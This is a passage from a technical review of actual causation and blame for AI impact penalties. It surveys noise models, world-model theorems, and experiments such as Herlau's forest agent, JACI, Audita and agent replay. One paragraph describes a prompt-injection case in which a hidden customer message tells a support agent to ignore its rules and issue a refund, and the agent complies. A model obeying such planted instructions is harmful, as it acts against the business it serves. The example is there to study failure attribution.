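| Broken | 25% | 25% |
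| Cracked | 30% | 25% |
| Intact | 20% | 50% |

To simulate this table, a program can divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals as wide as the probabilities, draw a random number and see which interval it lands in. Suppose the robot swings and the vase breaks. With the intervals in the order shown, the draw was between 0.25 and 0.5. If the robot had stayed still, the same draw would have landed in "cracked", so the vase would have been damaged either way. If we swap "cracked" and "intact", the same draw would have landed in "intact", and the swing is a but-for cause of the damage. The order of the intervals doesn't affect the probabilities, so no experiment can show which order is right.

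Oberst and Sontag propose selecting one answer by assuming a *Gumbel-max* model, in which each possible outcome gets a score equal to the logarithm of its probability plus a random number from a Gumbel distribution, and the outcome with the highest score happens. To find out what another action would have led to, we keep the random numbers and change only the probabilities. The outcome can then switch from "broken" to another outcome only if the new action multiplies that outcome's probability by a larger factor than the probability of "broken". In the example, staying still leaves the probability of "broken" unchanged, lowers that of "cracked" and raises that of "intact". The vase would therefore have been intact with a probability of about 23% and still broken with a probability of about 77%. Under the three ways of modeling the noise, the probability that the swing was a but-for cause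 of the damage is 0, 1 and 0.23, respectively.

Gumbel-max rules out some strange answers, such as an intact vase cracking in a world where cracks were less likely. But Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that no data can distinguish it from any other mechanism with the same probabilities. They also prove that with only two outcomes it implies *monotonicity*, meaning that an action never causes an outcome in some cases while preventing it in others. Under monotonicity, PN equals Tian and Pearl's lower bound. Gumbel-max therefore treats every lever like this as dead, and more generally gives the smallest but-for penalty that the data allow, which is worrying for an impact measure.

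Oberst and Sontag also show how a learned model can be misleading about individual cases. They trained a model on 1,000 records from a simulator of sepsis patients but withheld two variables, blood glucose and diabetes. In 10% of the records, the model implied that a patient who died would most likely have lived under a different treatment policy, although that policy was in fact worse. For one of these patients, all five simulated alternatives ended in discharge after treatment stopped, even though the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The paper uses such cases to flag records for doctors to review, but an agent that computes its own penalty has no such check.

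It is unclear whether a counterfactual world should share all of its randomness with the actual one. *Counterfactual Spaces* treats the amount of sharing as a modeling choice and gives the example of a coin flipped once in each world. The two flips can always match or be independent, and in both cases each flip lands heads half the time. If the ball's direction were independent in the two worlds, the vase would have had an even chance of surviving without the pull, so PN would be 1/2.

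Researchers make different choices about this for language models. In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025), all three levels collapse into one for questions about changing the model's input, so running the model on the new input answers the counterfactual question. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures* (2026), He, Shi and colleagues instead use Gumbel-max noise to model a coding agent's choices. They ask how changing one step would affect the agent's chance of success, given only what happened before that step. This is easier to answer than a question about actual causation, which also takes the final result into account. They still had to assume that they could replay the environment exactly and that the log contained everything the agent had seen. Across 499 episodes in which agents searched for the right files, the effects of single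 steps were too small to locate with a practical number of replays.

### Which variables the model contains

Noise isn't the only thing that data leave open. In a fully deterministic environment, verdicts can still depend on which variables the model includes.

In the forest fire where lightning and a match are each sufficient, for example, the lightning is part of a cause under the 2015 definition. If we add variables for how the fire started, the lightning becomes a cause by itself. We can calculate those variables from records of the lightning and the match, so the larger model contains no new information about what happened in any fire.

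Leaving variables out can make preemption look the same as a switch. Lee and Bareinboim prove this in a few lines, which we can follow using the vase. If we drop the variables for what hit the vase, the equation is

V = R or (C and not R)

If the ball is certain to be in flight, C = 1 and the equation becomes V = R or not R. In the switch example, the light comes on if either circuit has current, with C1 = S and C2 = not S. Substituting these gives Y = S or not S, which is the same equation with different variable names. A definition that uses only the equations and the context must therefore classify the swing and the switch the same way. If it implies that switches are not causes, it also implies that the arm didn't cause the breakage.

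An agent's world model can omit these variables because its time steps are too long. If the model predicts the room one second ahead, and the arm and the ball would both reach the vase within that second, it will predict a broken vase whatever the robot does. Its predictions are correct, but they don't show whether the arm or the ball hit the vase.

### What plays the part of "ball hits"

Even a model with short time steps may not have a separate variable for whether the ball hits. Many learned models store the state as a list of numbers, trained only to make predictions accurate. Halpern and Hitchcock explain that to establish that one event preempted another, a model needs a variable whose value depends on which of them was the actual cause. They also show that in the rock-throwing case, merging the two "hits" variables into one, with one value for Suzy's rock and the other for Billy's,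 makes it impossible to establish that the bottle's shattering depended on Suzy's throw.

Even a more careful merger can change which events count as causes. Suppose a learned model has a single feature H for what hits the vase first, with the values "arm", "ball" and "nothing", and the vase breaks unless H is "nothing". In the original model, the arm and the ball never both hit the intact vase, so H contains the same information as RH and CH together. But we can no longer freeze "the ball doesn't hit" while letting the arm miss. If we freeze H at "arm", the vase breaks even when the arm stays still, and if we don't freeze H, the ball hits and breaks it. The arm smashed the vase and the ball never touched it, yet the swing and the ball's flight are each part of a joint cause under the 2015 definition, and each is a cause under the earlier definitions.

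The same thing can happen whenever a model recodes its state. We can replace any two numbers in the state with their sum and difference, adjust the rest of the network to compensate, and get identical predictions. But freezing the sum or the difference is a different intervention from freezing either of the original numbers, and prediction error gives no reason to prefer one version over the other.

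*Causality Without Causal Models* makes this dependence explicit. It defines A as a cause of B if B would not have happened without A, given some true statement C that we hold fixed and that belongs to a chosen language. If the language includes "the ball didn't hit", the swing passes this test. But someone has to decide which statements the language allows. If C could be "the robot swung or the vase is whole", then removing the swing while keeping C true would make the vase whole by logic alone, and a statement of the same form would let any event pass the test for any outcome.

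### Witness worlds outside the training data

Even if the model has separate variables RH and CH, all three definitions rely on the witness world where the arm stays still and the ball in flight doesn't hit, either to count the swing as a cause or to rule out the ball as one. The equation for CH makes this world impossible, so it never appears in data that follow the equations.

A network trained on such data could compute whether the vase breaks in at least two ways:

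- V = RH or CH
- V = RH or C

The two equations agree in all four situations that can arise from R and C, and disagree only in the witness world, where the vase survives under the first and breaks under the second. If the network has learned the second, it treats the arm and the ball alike. Nothing here is random, and the robot could have tried every action in every situation without discovering which equation is right.

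More varied experience would help. If the agent has seen someone catch a ball in front of a vase, it has evidence that a ball in flight doesn't break a vase by itself. But it would need similar experience for each variable it might freeze, and a search for witnesses freezes many combinations at once.

There is some evidence that a network can apply what it has learned to states it has never seen, even impossible ones. Richens and Everitt describe a study of a language model that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside the network and changed it, sometimes to positions outside the training data, and the network's predictions changed to match the new board. But the rules of Othello specify which moves are legal from any arrangement of pieces, whereas "the ball doesn't hit" leaves open where the ball goes. It could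 vanish, stop in mid-air or bounce into a lamp, and each would affect the rest of the room differently.

### What capable agents must have learned

Two sets of theorems from Google DeepMind show that sufficiently capable agents must have learned a good deal about how their environment works, which gives some reason for optimism.

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that if an agent makes good decisions even after a wide range of interventions on its environment, then for almost all environments one can reconstruct a *causal Bayesian network* from its choices. This network is a graph of which variables influence which, together with the probability of each variable's values given its parents. The reconstruction is exact for an optimal agent and approximate for a nearly optimal one. One can use the network to predict the effects of any intervention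 on the variables it covers. If CH is one of these variables, the agent must know what happens when the ball fails to hit, so its knowledge would cover the witness world.

The result falls short of what an impact measure needs in three ways:

- A causal Bayesian network contains probabilities but not how the noise enters. For both levers, it says that the vase breaks with probability 1/2 whether or not the robot pulls.
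- The network covers only variables that influence the agent's utility. A vase that the reward function ignores need not appear in it, and side effects are often on things the reward function ignores.
- The proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't affect the part of the environment that determines its utility, as when a program labels images. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to other agents, because the assumption mainly simplifies the proofs.

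Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, do consider agents that change their environment. Their agent pursues goals with up to n stages, and its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. They prove that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate of every transition probability p, with an error of at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

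An experiment with 20 states and 5 actions recovered accurate transition probabilities even from agents that failed completely at some goals. But agents that optimize only for the immediate result of their next action need not have learned any world model.

The bound is weak for rare events. If an agent with δ = 0 can handle goals with 101 stages, the error in the estimated probability of a transition is at most about 0.07 when the true probability is 0.5. For an accident with probability 0.001, the error can be as large as 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. The agent could therefore be this capable without having learned that the accident is possible. The theorem also covers only states that the agent can reach, which excludes the impossible witness worlds.

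Richens and colleagues also point out that transition probabilities usually don't determine how variables influence each other within a single time step. If the arm hits the vase and the vase breaks in the same step, the model can predict both events without representing that one causes the other. The paper lists attribution among the things a world model can support only with "additional structural assumptions". The theorem assumes the agent sees the whole state, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that don't.

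### Bounds, averages and rules for choosing variables

One reply is to use the bounds directly. Before acting, an agent needs the probability that its action will lead to damage that would not otherwise happen. Tian and Pearl's results put this between max(0, p₁ − p₀) and min(p₁, 1 − p₀). For the lever, the range is 0 to 0.5. For an action that leaves a 1% risk unchanged, it is 0 to 0.01, so the uncertainty matters much less when damage is unlikely.

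The designer still has to choose a point in the range. The lower end is the increase in risk, which the agent can calculate from an ordinary world model, but a penalty based on it would never penalize pulling the live lever. The upper end is safer but can penalize an agent for reducing risk. If an action lowers the risk of a breakage from 3% to 1%, the upper end is 1%, as if the action were responsible for every remaining breakage.

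Incomplete information about which variables influence which can narrow the range, as *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows. *Identification of Probabilities of Causation* (2025) gives explicit bounds for variables with more than two values. Both papers deal with but-for dependence, so a designer would need further results to bound a Halpern–Pearl verdict in cases of preemption.

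Halpern and Hitchcock suggest another option, which is to assign probabilities to causal models and then calculate the probability that one event caused another, as the degree of blame also does. If the agent gives the model with the live lever a probability of 0.2, the probability that its pull caused the breakage is 0.2. But both models predict every experimental result equally well, so by Bayes' rule no experiment by the agent will ever change the 0.2. The penalty will always depend on whatever starting probability the designer or the training process supplied.

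Halpern and Hitchcock offer some rules for choosing variables. A model should have enough variables to distinguish the rival causes, and each variable should have enough values to predict the effects of interventions correctly. For example, if a hard push opens a stuck door but any push sets off the alarm, a variable that records only whether there was a hard push can't predict the alarm. Different variables shouldn't describe logically related events, and the values of a single variable should exclude each other. The merged feature H would break this last rule if the arm and the ball could hit at the same moment. If adding more variables stops changing the verdict, that is a good reason to trust the model.

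An agent can check some of these rules itself. For example, failed predictions would show that it needs another value for the door. But it can't always tell from its data whether two things that have never happened together could, and Halpern and Hitchcock acknowledge that their rules usually leave more than one acceptable model. A designer could instead choose named variables in advance and train the world model to represent each one separately. That would settle what "ball hits" refers to, and experiments on the named variables could then test the equations that connect them, but it would not reveal whether the lever is live.

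## Experiments with agents that compute actual causes

An agent trained on a penalty of this kind would have to learn a model of its environment, use that model to work out what its actions caused, and lose reward accordingly. No published experiment appears to have combined all three. Researchers have tested the parts separately, with penalties based on a hand-written causal model, networks that learn which objects affected which, and tools that rerun a recorded episode with one step changed.

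### A camper and a pyromaniac

Herlau (2022) ran the closest test in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*. An agent in a dry forest receives a reward of 10 for camping at a safe spot or 20 for camping at an unsafe one that is easier to reach. Camping at the unsafe spot burns down the forest, which carries a reward of −100. A pyromaniac also has a 10% chance of setting the forest alight at each step, so it eventually burns whatever the agent does. The agent's total reward is therefore −90 if it camps at the safe spot and −80 if it camps at the unsafe one. An inaction baseline that compared final states would not help, because the forest also burns if the agent does nothing.

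Herlau wrote the causal model by hand. A is the agent's choice (0 for not camping, 1 for safe camping, 2 for unsafe camping), P is 1 if the pyromaniac starts a fire, and F is 1 if the forest burns:

F = 1 if A = 2 or P = 1, and otherwise F = 0

The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates by trial and error how much reward each action leads to in each state. Herlau's algorithm changes the reward as follows:

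1. While the agent acts, keep a running estimate of how soon each known cause of fire tends to happen after each action.
2. When the forest burns, read the values of A and P from the episode and find all the actual causes of F = 1.
3. Give each cause a blame score for how much the agent hastened it.
4. Replace the usual −100 with −100 times the highest blame score, and update the agent's estimates.

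The blame score is 1 − T/T⁺, where T is the expected number of steps until the cause happens, given what the agent did, and T⁺ is the longest the agent could have delayed it. The algorithm needs this score because the pyromaniac's arson is also an actual cause of fire, and the agent shouldn't be penalized for that. Asking whether the agent changed the probability of the arson would give the wrong answer, because an episode ends when the forest burns, so an agent that burns it first appears to have prevented the arson.

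Herlau trained 50 agents of each kind and tested each on 100 episodes:

| | Return, penalized agent | Return, ordinary Q-learning | Blame for the agent's own fire | Blame for the pyromaniac's fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions always work | −90.0 | −80.0 | 0.989 | 0.002 |
| Actions sometimes fail | −90.6 | −82.3 | 0.741 | 0.016 |

The ordinary agent learned to burn down the forest, and the penalized agent learned to camp safely. The returns in the table include the full −100 for the fire, so the penalized agent gave up about 10 points to avoid being a cause. Under its modified reward, safe camping was worth about 9.8 and unsafe camping about −79.

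Herlau supplied the variables, the equations, the rule for reading the variables from the state, and the one outcome that mattered. These are most of what an agent using an impact measure would have to work out on its own. Herlau's agent learned only how its actions affected A and P. Herlau acknowledges that adjusting the reward directly could also prevent the fire, but argues that such adjustments should be based on a causal analysis.

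The simulation also tests less than the story suggests. P stays at its default value of 0 unless the pyromaniac has already started a fire, so if the agent burns the forest first, the episode ends and the model records A = 2 and P = 0. Because the model leaves out the fire the pyromaniac would have started later, the agent's choice is a but-for cause in that context, and the ordinary but-for test would have given the same verdict.

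The choice of definition would have mattered if the model had recorded both fires, as it does when lightning and a match are each enough to burn the forest. Herlau uses the 2001 form and calls the practical differences between definitions minute. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can learn from a penalty based on causal verdicts, but not that the Halpern–Pearl definitions improve the penalty.

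### Networks that learn which objects mattered

In *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*, Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wanted to find causes without a hand-written model. They first narrowed the definition of an actual cause, because existing definitions count too many things as causes. Suppose a robot pushes a block from position 50 to position 52 while an obstacle stands at position 20. The obstacle is a but-for cause of the block's movement, because the block would have stopped if the obstacle had been right in front of it. By the same reasoning, every object in the room is a cause. An impact measure with the same flaw would count whatever a robot does as a cause of a vase staying whole, because the robot could have smashed it.

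Their solution is to divide the possible states into regions and label each region with the variables that matter there. Within a region, the outcome must not depend on any variable missing from the label. Many divisions satisfy this, so they multiply each region's number of states by the number of variables in its label and choose the division with the smallest sum. An event is a *functional actual cause* if it passes a test like the one in the 2015 definition and the actual state lies in the region labeled with the event's variables. In a small experiment with 12 states, the obstacle counted as a cause only in the two states where it was directly in the mover's way.

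Trying every division is possible only in tiny examples, so Chuck and colleagues developed JACI, an algorithm that trains two neural networks together on recorded states. The first network takes a state and selects some of its objects. The second predicts the outcome from those objects alone. Training minimizes the number of selected objects plus a multiple of the prediction error, so the first network learns to select an object only if the prediction is worse without it.

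The experiments compared JACI with three ways of getting the same information from an ordinary predictive network: measuring how sensitive the prediction is to each object, reading the network's attention weights, and randomly replacing an object's state to see how much the prediction varies. The table gives the percentage of errors in identifying actual causes, using the best threshold for each rival method.

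| Environment | JACI | Sensitivity | Attention | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One possible cause | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| Three possible causes | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Chain of three variables | 9.3 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| One possible cause, 20 numbers per variable | 7.7 | 8.0 | 43 | 45 |
| Pushing a block among obstacles | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Small version of the game Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

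JACI did best in every row, although its lead over the sensitivity method almost disappeared when each variable consisted of 20 numbers. It also needed tuning, because it could otherwise end up selecting every object or none.

In the last two environments, the correct answers came from the simulator's record of which objects had interacted. This information is useful for an impact measure. When the vase breaks, the arm is touching it and the ball is not, so a network that detects contact could distinguish the arm from the ball. But JACI identifies causes one time step at a time, and a penalty has to connect an action to consequences many steps later. Someone would have to decide how to link the steps, and chaining direct causes, as the NESS test does, would again count a switch as a cause.

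A follow-up, *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), tests whether one object would have moved differently if another had been absent. Its test made fewer errors than JACI and several other methods on datasets of one to two million states, including simulations of a robot playing air hockey and a robot arm in a kitchen. However, this is a but-for test, so if two objects were each sufficient to move a third, the test would miss both.

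### What the agent changed

In *Did I Do That?*, Corcoll, Mohamed and Vicente (2021) asked which changes on the screen an agent had controlled, a question closer to that of an impact measure. They rejected the test of whether *some* other action would have made a difference, because by that test an agent standing idle next to a box controls the box. They also rejected comparing the agent's action with doing nothing. If an agent does nothing while a bomb is about to explode beside it, it loses health, but this comparison would not attribute the loss to the agent.

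They instead took from Halpern and Hitchcock the idea of comparing what happened with what is normal, and defined normal as the average over all the actions available:

controlled effect = effect of the action taken − average effect of all actions

This avoids choosing a null action, but the result depends on the list of actions. Suppose the agent has five actions and stays beside the bomb. The formula attributes 80% of the lost health to the agent if the other four actions would all have taken it to safety, but 20% if only one would have. As with an inaction baseline, the formula assigns no effect to smashing a vase that would have broken anyway.

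Their network learns this split from 500,000 random actions without any labels. One branch predicts the change on the screen without receiving the action as input, which pushes its prediction towards the average. A second branch receives the action and predicts the remainder, which is the controlled effect.

To test the network, they trained classifiers to identify what had changed using only the pixels marked as controlled. The scores below are F1 scores, which account for both missed changes and false alarms, with 1 being a perfect score. The rival method learns to predict which action the agent took and marks the parts of the screen that help with the prediction.

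| What changed | Controlled-effects network | Action-guessing network |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's position, in a game with a randomly moving spider | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Boxes that the agent pushes | 0.78 | 0.32 |
| Lights that the agent turns on with distant buttons | 0.93 | 0.41 |
| Agent's position in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The competing method predicted the action correctly about 88% of the time but often ignored the boxes and lights, because the agent's movement was enough to identify the action. The new network's score for boxes varied a lot between runs.

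Corcoll and colleagues then encouraged exploration by rewarding agents during training for controlled effects they had not produced before. In the box-pushing game, agents with this bonus quickly learned to move boxes to their targets, while agents with a bonus based on guessing actions learned to place only one. A designer could instead subtract the same signal from the reward as an impact penalty, but Corcoll and colleagues did not test this.

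### Several decision-makers

When agents act in turn, what one does may depend on what it saw another do. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, by Stelios Triantafyllou, Adish Singla and Goran Radanovic, gives an example where the 2015 definition gets the wrong result because of this dependence. A bodyguard puts an antidote in the victim's water. An assassin sees this, puts poison in the wine, and the victim dies. If we hold the poison fixed in the wine and move the antidote there, the victim lives, so the bodyguard's choice is a cause of the death under the definition. But the bodyguard had no control over the outcome, because the assassin would have poisoned whichever drink lacked the antidote. Adding a normality ordering doesn't solve the problem, because if a world with poison and antidote in the same drink is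 abnormal, the death has no cause, not even the poisoning.

Their own definition starts with a smallest set of actions that, if changed, would have changed the outcome. An action in this set is part of the cause if the agent would have had the same information in the changed world. Otherwise, it is part of the contingency. In the example, changing the assassin's choice alone saves the victim, so only the poisoning is a cause.

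This definition handles a case that productive actual causation could not, in which one AI agent carries out a harmful task while another waits to take over. To prevent the harm, we have to stop the first agent and keep the second one idle. The second agent would have seen something different in that world, so its idleness is only a contingency. The cause is the first agent's action, which has a degree of responsibility of 1/2.

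The definition handles the vase case less well because it allows changes only to agents' actions, not to the ball's flight. If the ball's flight is part of the environment and the robot can only swing or stay still, no change of action saves the vase, so the swing is not a cause. If the child counts as an agent, the swing and the throw are equal parts of a joint cause.

The experiments used a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes. The task was to find which plays caused a team not to win. One five-round draw had 19 combinations of cause and contingency. In six-round games, where the team makes 12 plays, the 2015 definition usually included in the cause at least two plays that belonged in the contingency. It also tended to produce at least four causes with unnecessary contingencies. Removing those causes changed Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility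 in only one of 250 games, but it changed some of the paper's own measures much more.

Those experiments searched every combination of up to four plays and assumed that the context, including all the random draws, was known. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) relaxes both requirements. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs use to spend most of their time on promising moves. The adapted search favors changes that have already revealed a cause or brought the losing team closer to winning.

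| Game, ten cards per player | Steps for exhaustive search | Most steps the tree search needed |
|---|---|---|
| Euchre | Over 10 billion | 420,000 |
| Spades | Over 6.2 billion | 350,000 |

In both games, the tree search found the exact degrees of responsibility in every run when the context was known. Triantafyllou and Radanovic also hid the random draws and inferred them from the record of play, using the Gumbel-max assumption about noise. They sampled ten possible contexts for each game and averaged the results. More than 75% of runs came within 0.25 of the correct degree for every agent, on a scale from 0 to 1. Further searching didn't remove the error, because the record didn't contain enough information about the hidden draws. The rules of the game and the players' strategies were known exactly in these experiments, so an agent with a learned model would presumably do worse.

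### Rerunning recorded runs of language-model agents

When an agent works in software, researchers can often return to an earlier point in a run, change a step and let the agent continue, using the real system in place of a world model. Shah (2026) uses this method in *Causal Agent Replay* to find which step made a language-model agent fail. In one example, a customer sends a support agent a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. Issuing the refund is the harmful act, but it follows from the decision one step earlier.

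The tool restores the state before a given step, has the same model choose that step again, and continues to the end. It repeats this many times to estimate how often the run still fails. An early, irrelevant step can look important because redoing it also redoes every later decision. Shah therefore picks the *latest* step where choosing again still makes a clear difference, since the failure is mostly determined after that.

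This rule picks out a single step, so for failures that need two mistakes, Shah also computes Shapley values, which divide the effect among the steps. In a small artificial model where the run fails only if two steps both go wrong, the values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for a third, which add up to roughly the correct total of 0.91. In another artificial model, with three steps, the tool correctly identified the middle one as decisive.

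Shah checked accuracy only on such artificial models. The demonstrations used simulated tools because rerunning real ones could have side effects. Like any but-for test, the method would also fail to identify an agent as a cause of a file's deletion if a scheduled cleanup would have deleted the file shortly afterward.

Audita, the system that Du and Chen designed for investigating failures among AI agents, does use the 2015 definition. Each agent signs its commands, says which earlier messages it is acting on and states what effect the command should have. After a failure, Audita works in three stages:

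1. It discards any command whose intended effect never happened or never contributed to the failure.
2. It searches the remaining commands for causes under the 2015 definition and computes a degree of responsibility for each agent.
3. It reruns the system without each proposed cause, and reports the cause only if the failure becomes less likely.

Audita also records each agent's duties and treats not sending a required message as a possible cause. An agent is culpable only if it violated a duty and contributed to the failure.

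Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems and on simulated accidents in a robot facility. The table gives the total difference between the reported and correct degrees of responsibility, so lower is better.

| Method | Mathematics team | Robot accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole record | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Removing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
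| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Full Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |

A version of Audita that never sees the correct answers to the mathematics problems scored 0.159, slightly better than the full version. But without the duties, Audita did no better on the mathematics team than removing one step at a time, so the improvement there came from the duties, which also determine what counts as the correct answer in this test. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty, the verdict on who was culpable changed in 69.8% of cases.

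The perfect score on the robot accidents is weak evidence about how well the 2015 definition handles preemption. Du and Chen prove that freezing variables never helps to show that something is a cause in any of their scenarios, as is also true in fault trees. The first stage handles preemption by discarding the command that had no effect, so the 2015 definition only has to find the smallest joint causes. The method that removes one step at a time also made no errors on the preemption accidents, which is possible only if removing the real cause prevented the accident. This suggests that these scenarios had no backup ready to cause the same harm. The vase case does have a backup, because the ball would hit the vase in a faithful rerun without the swing. The third stage would therefore reject the swing as a cause unless the rerun also kept the ball from hitting the vase.

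The exact search was fast only for small incidents:

| Commands that could interact | Time per incident |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 seconds |
| 8 | 0.92 seconds |
| 12 | 15 seconds |
| 14 | 62 seconds |

The time roughly doubles with each added command, so 20 commands would take over an hour. Exact reruns also require fixed model weights, fixed random seeds and running one replay at a time. Du and Chen tried a reduced version on Who&When, a benchmark of 184 recorded failures that nobody can rerun. This version identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for language models that only read the record.

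Rerunning avoids many of the problems with learned models because the real agents respond to the change. For an impact penalty, though, the agent needs to know what its action would cause before it acts. An agent working on a database could try the action on a copy, then rerun the copy without the action. A kitchen robot has no copy of the kitchen, so it would still need a world model.

### Recent work on training and planning

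Several papers from 2025 and 2026 come close to training an agent on actual causes, but each replaces one of the necessary parts. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) trains language models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to use customer-service tools, and gives each step credit or blame according to its responsibility for the result. A larger language model judges this responsibility from the record of the run. As the paper notes, the record of a failed run with two errors doesn't show whether either error alone would have caused the failure or both were needed, so the method assigns responsibility by a fixed convention instead of computing actual causes.

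*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a causal definition of harm into the learning process. Under its definition, an action harms an individual if an alternative would have given that individual a better outcome, even if the action works better on average. This is a but-for comparison, like the counterfactual harm of Richens, Beard and Thompson, so it has the same problem with the doomed vase.

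*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) uses a learned causal model to choose actions. Its planner simulates each candidate action, rejects any that leads to a state the designer has marked as unsafe, and defers if none are left. This requires predicting what will happen after an action, but not determining whether the action caused it. The paper also reports that an earlier version of the model learned an empty causal graph in every run, meaning it found no variable that influenced another.

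*Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems* (2025) applies the definition itself most fully. It uses a version of actual causation for stochastic systems to find causes of safety violations in two standard control problems, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, and in a simulated F-16 autopilot. To keep the search manageable, it first looks for causes in a simplified model and adds detail where needed. It leaves for future work both systems where an agent still has choices to make and the training of agents.
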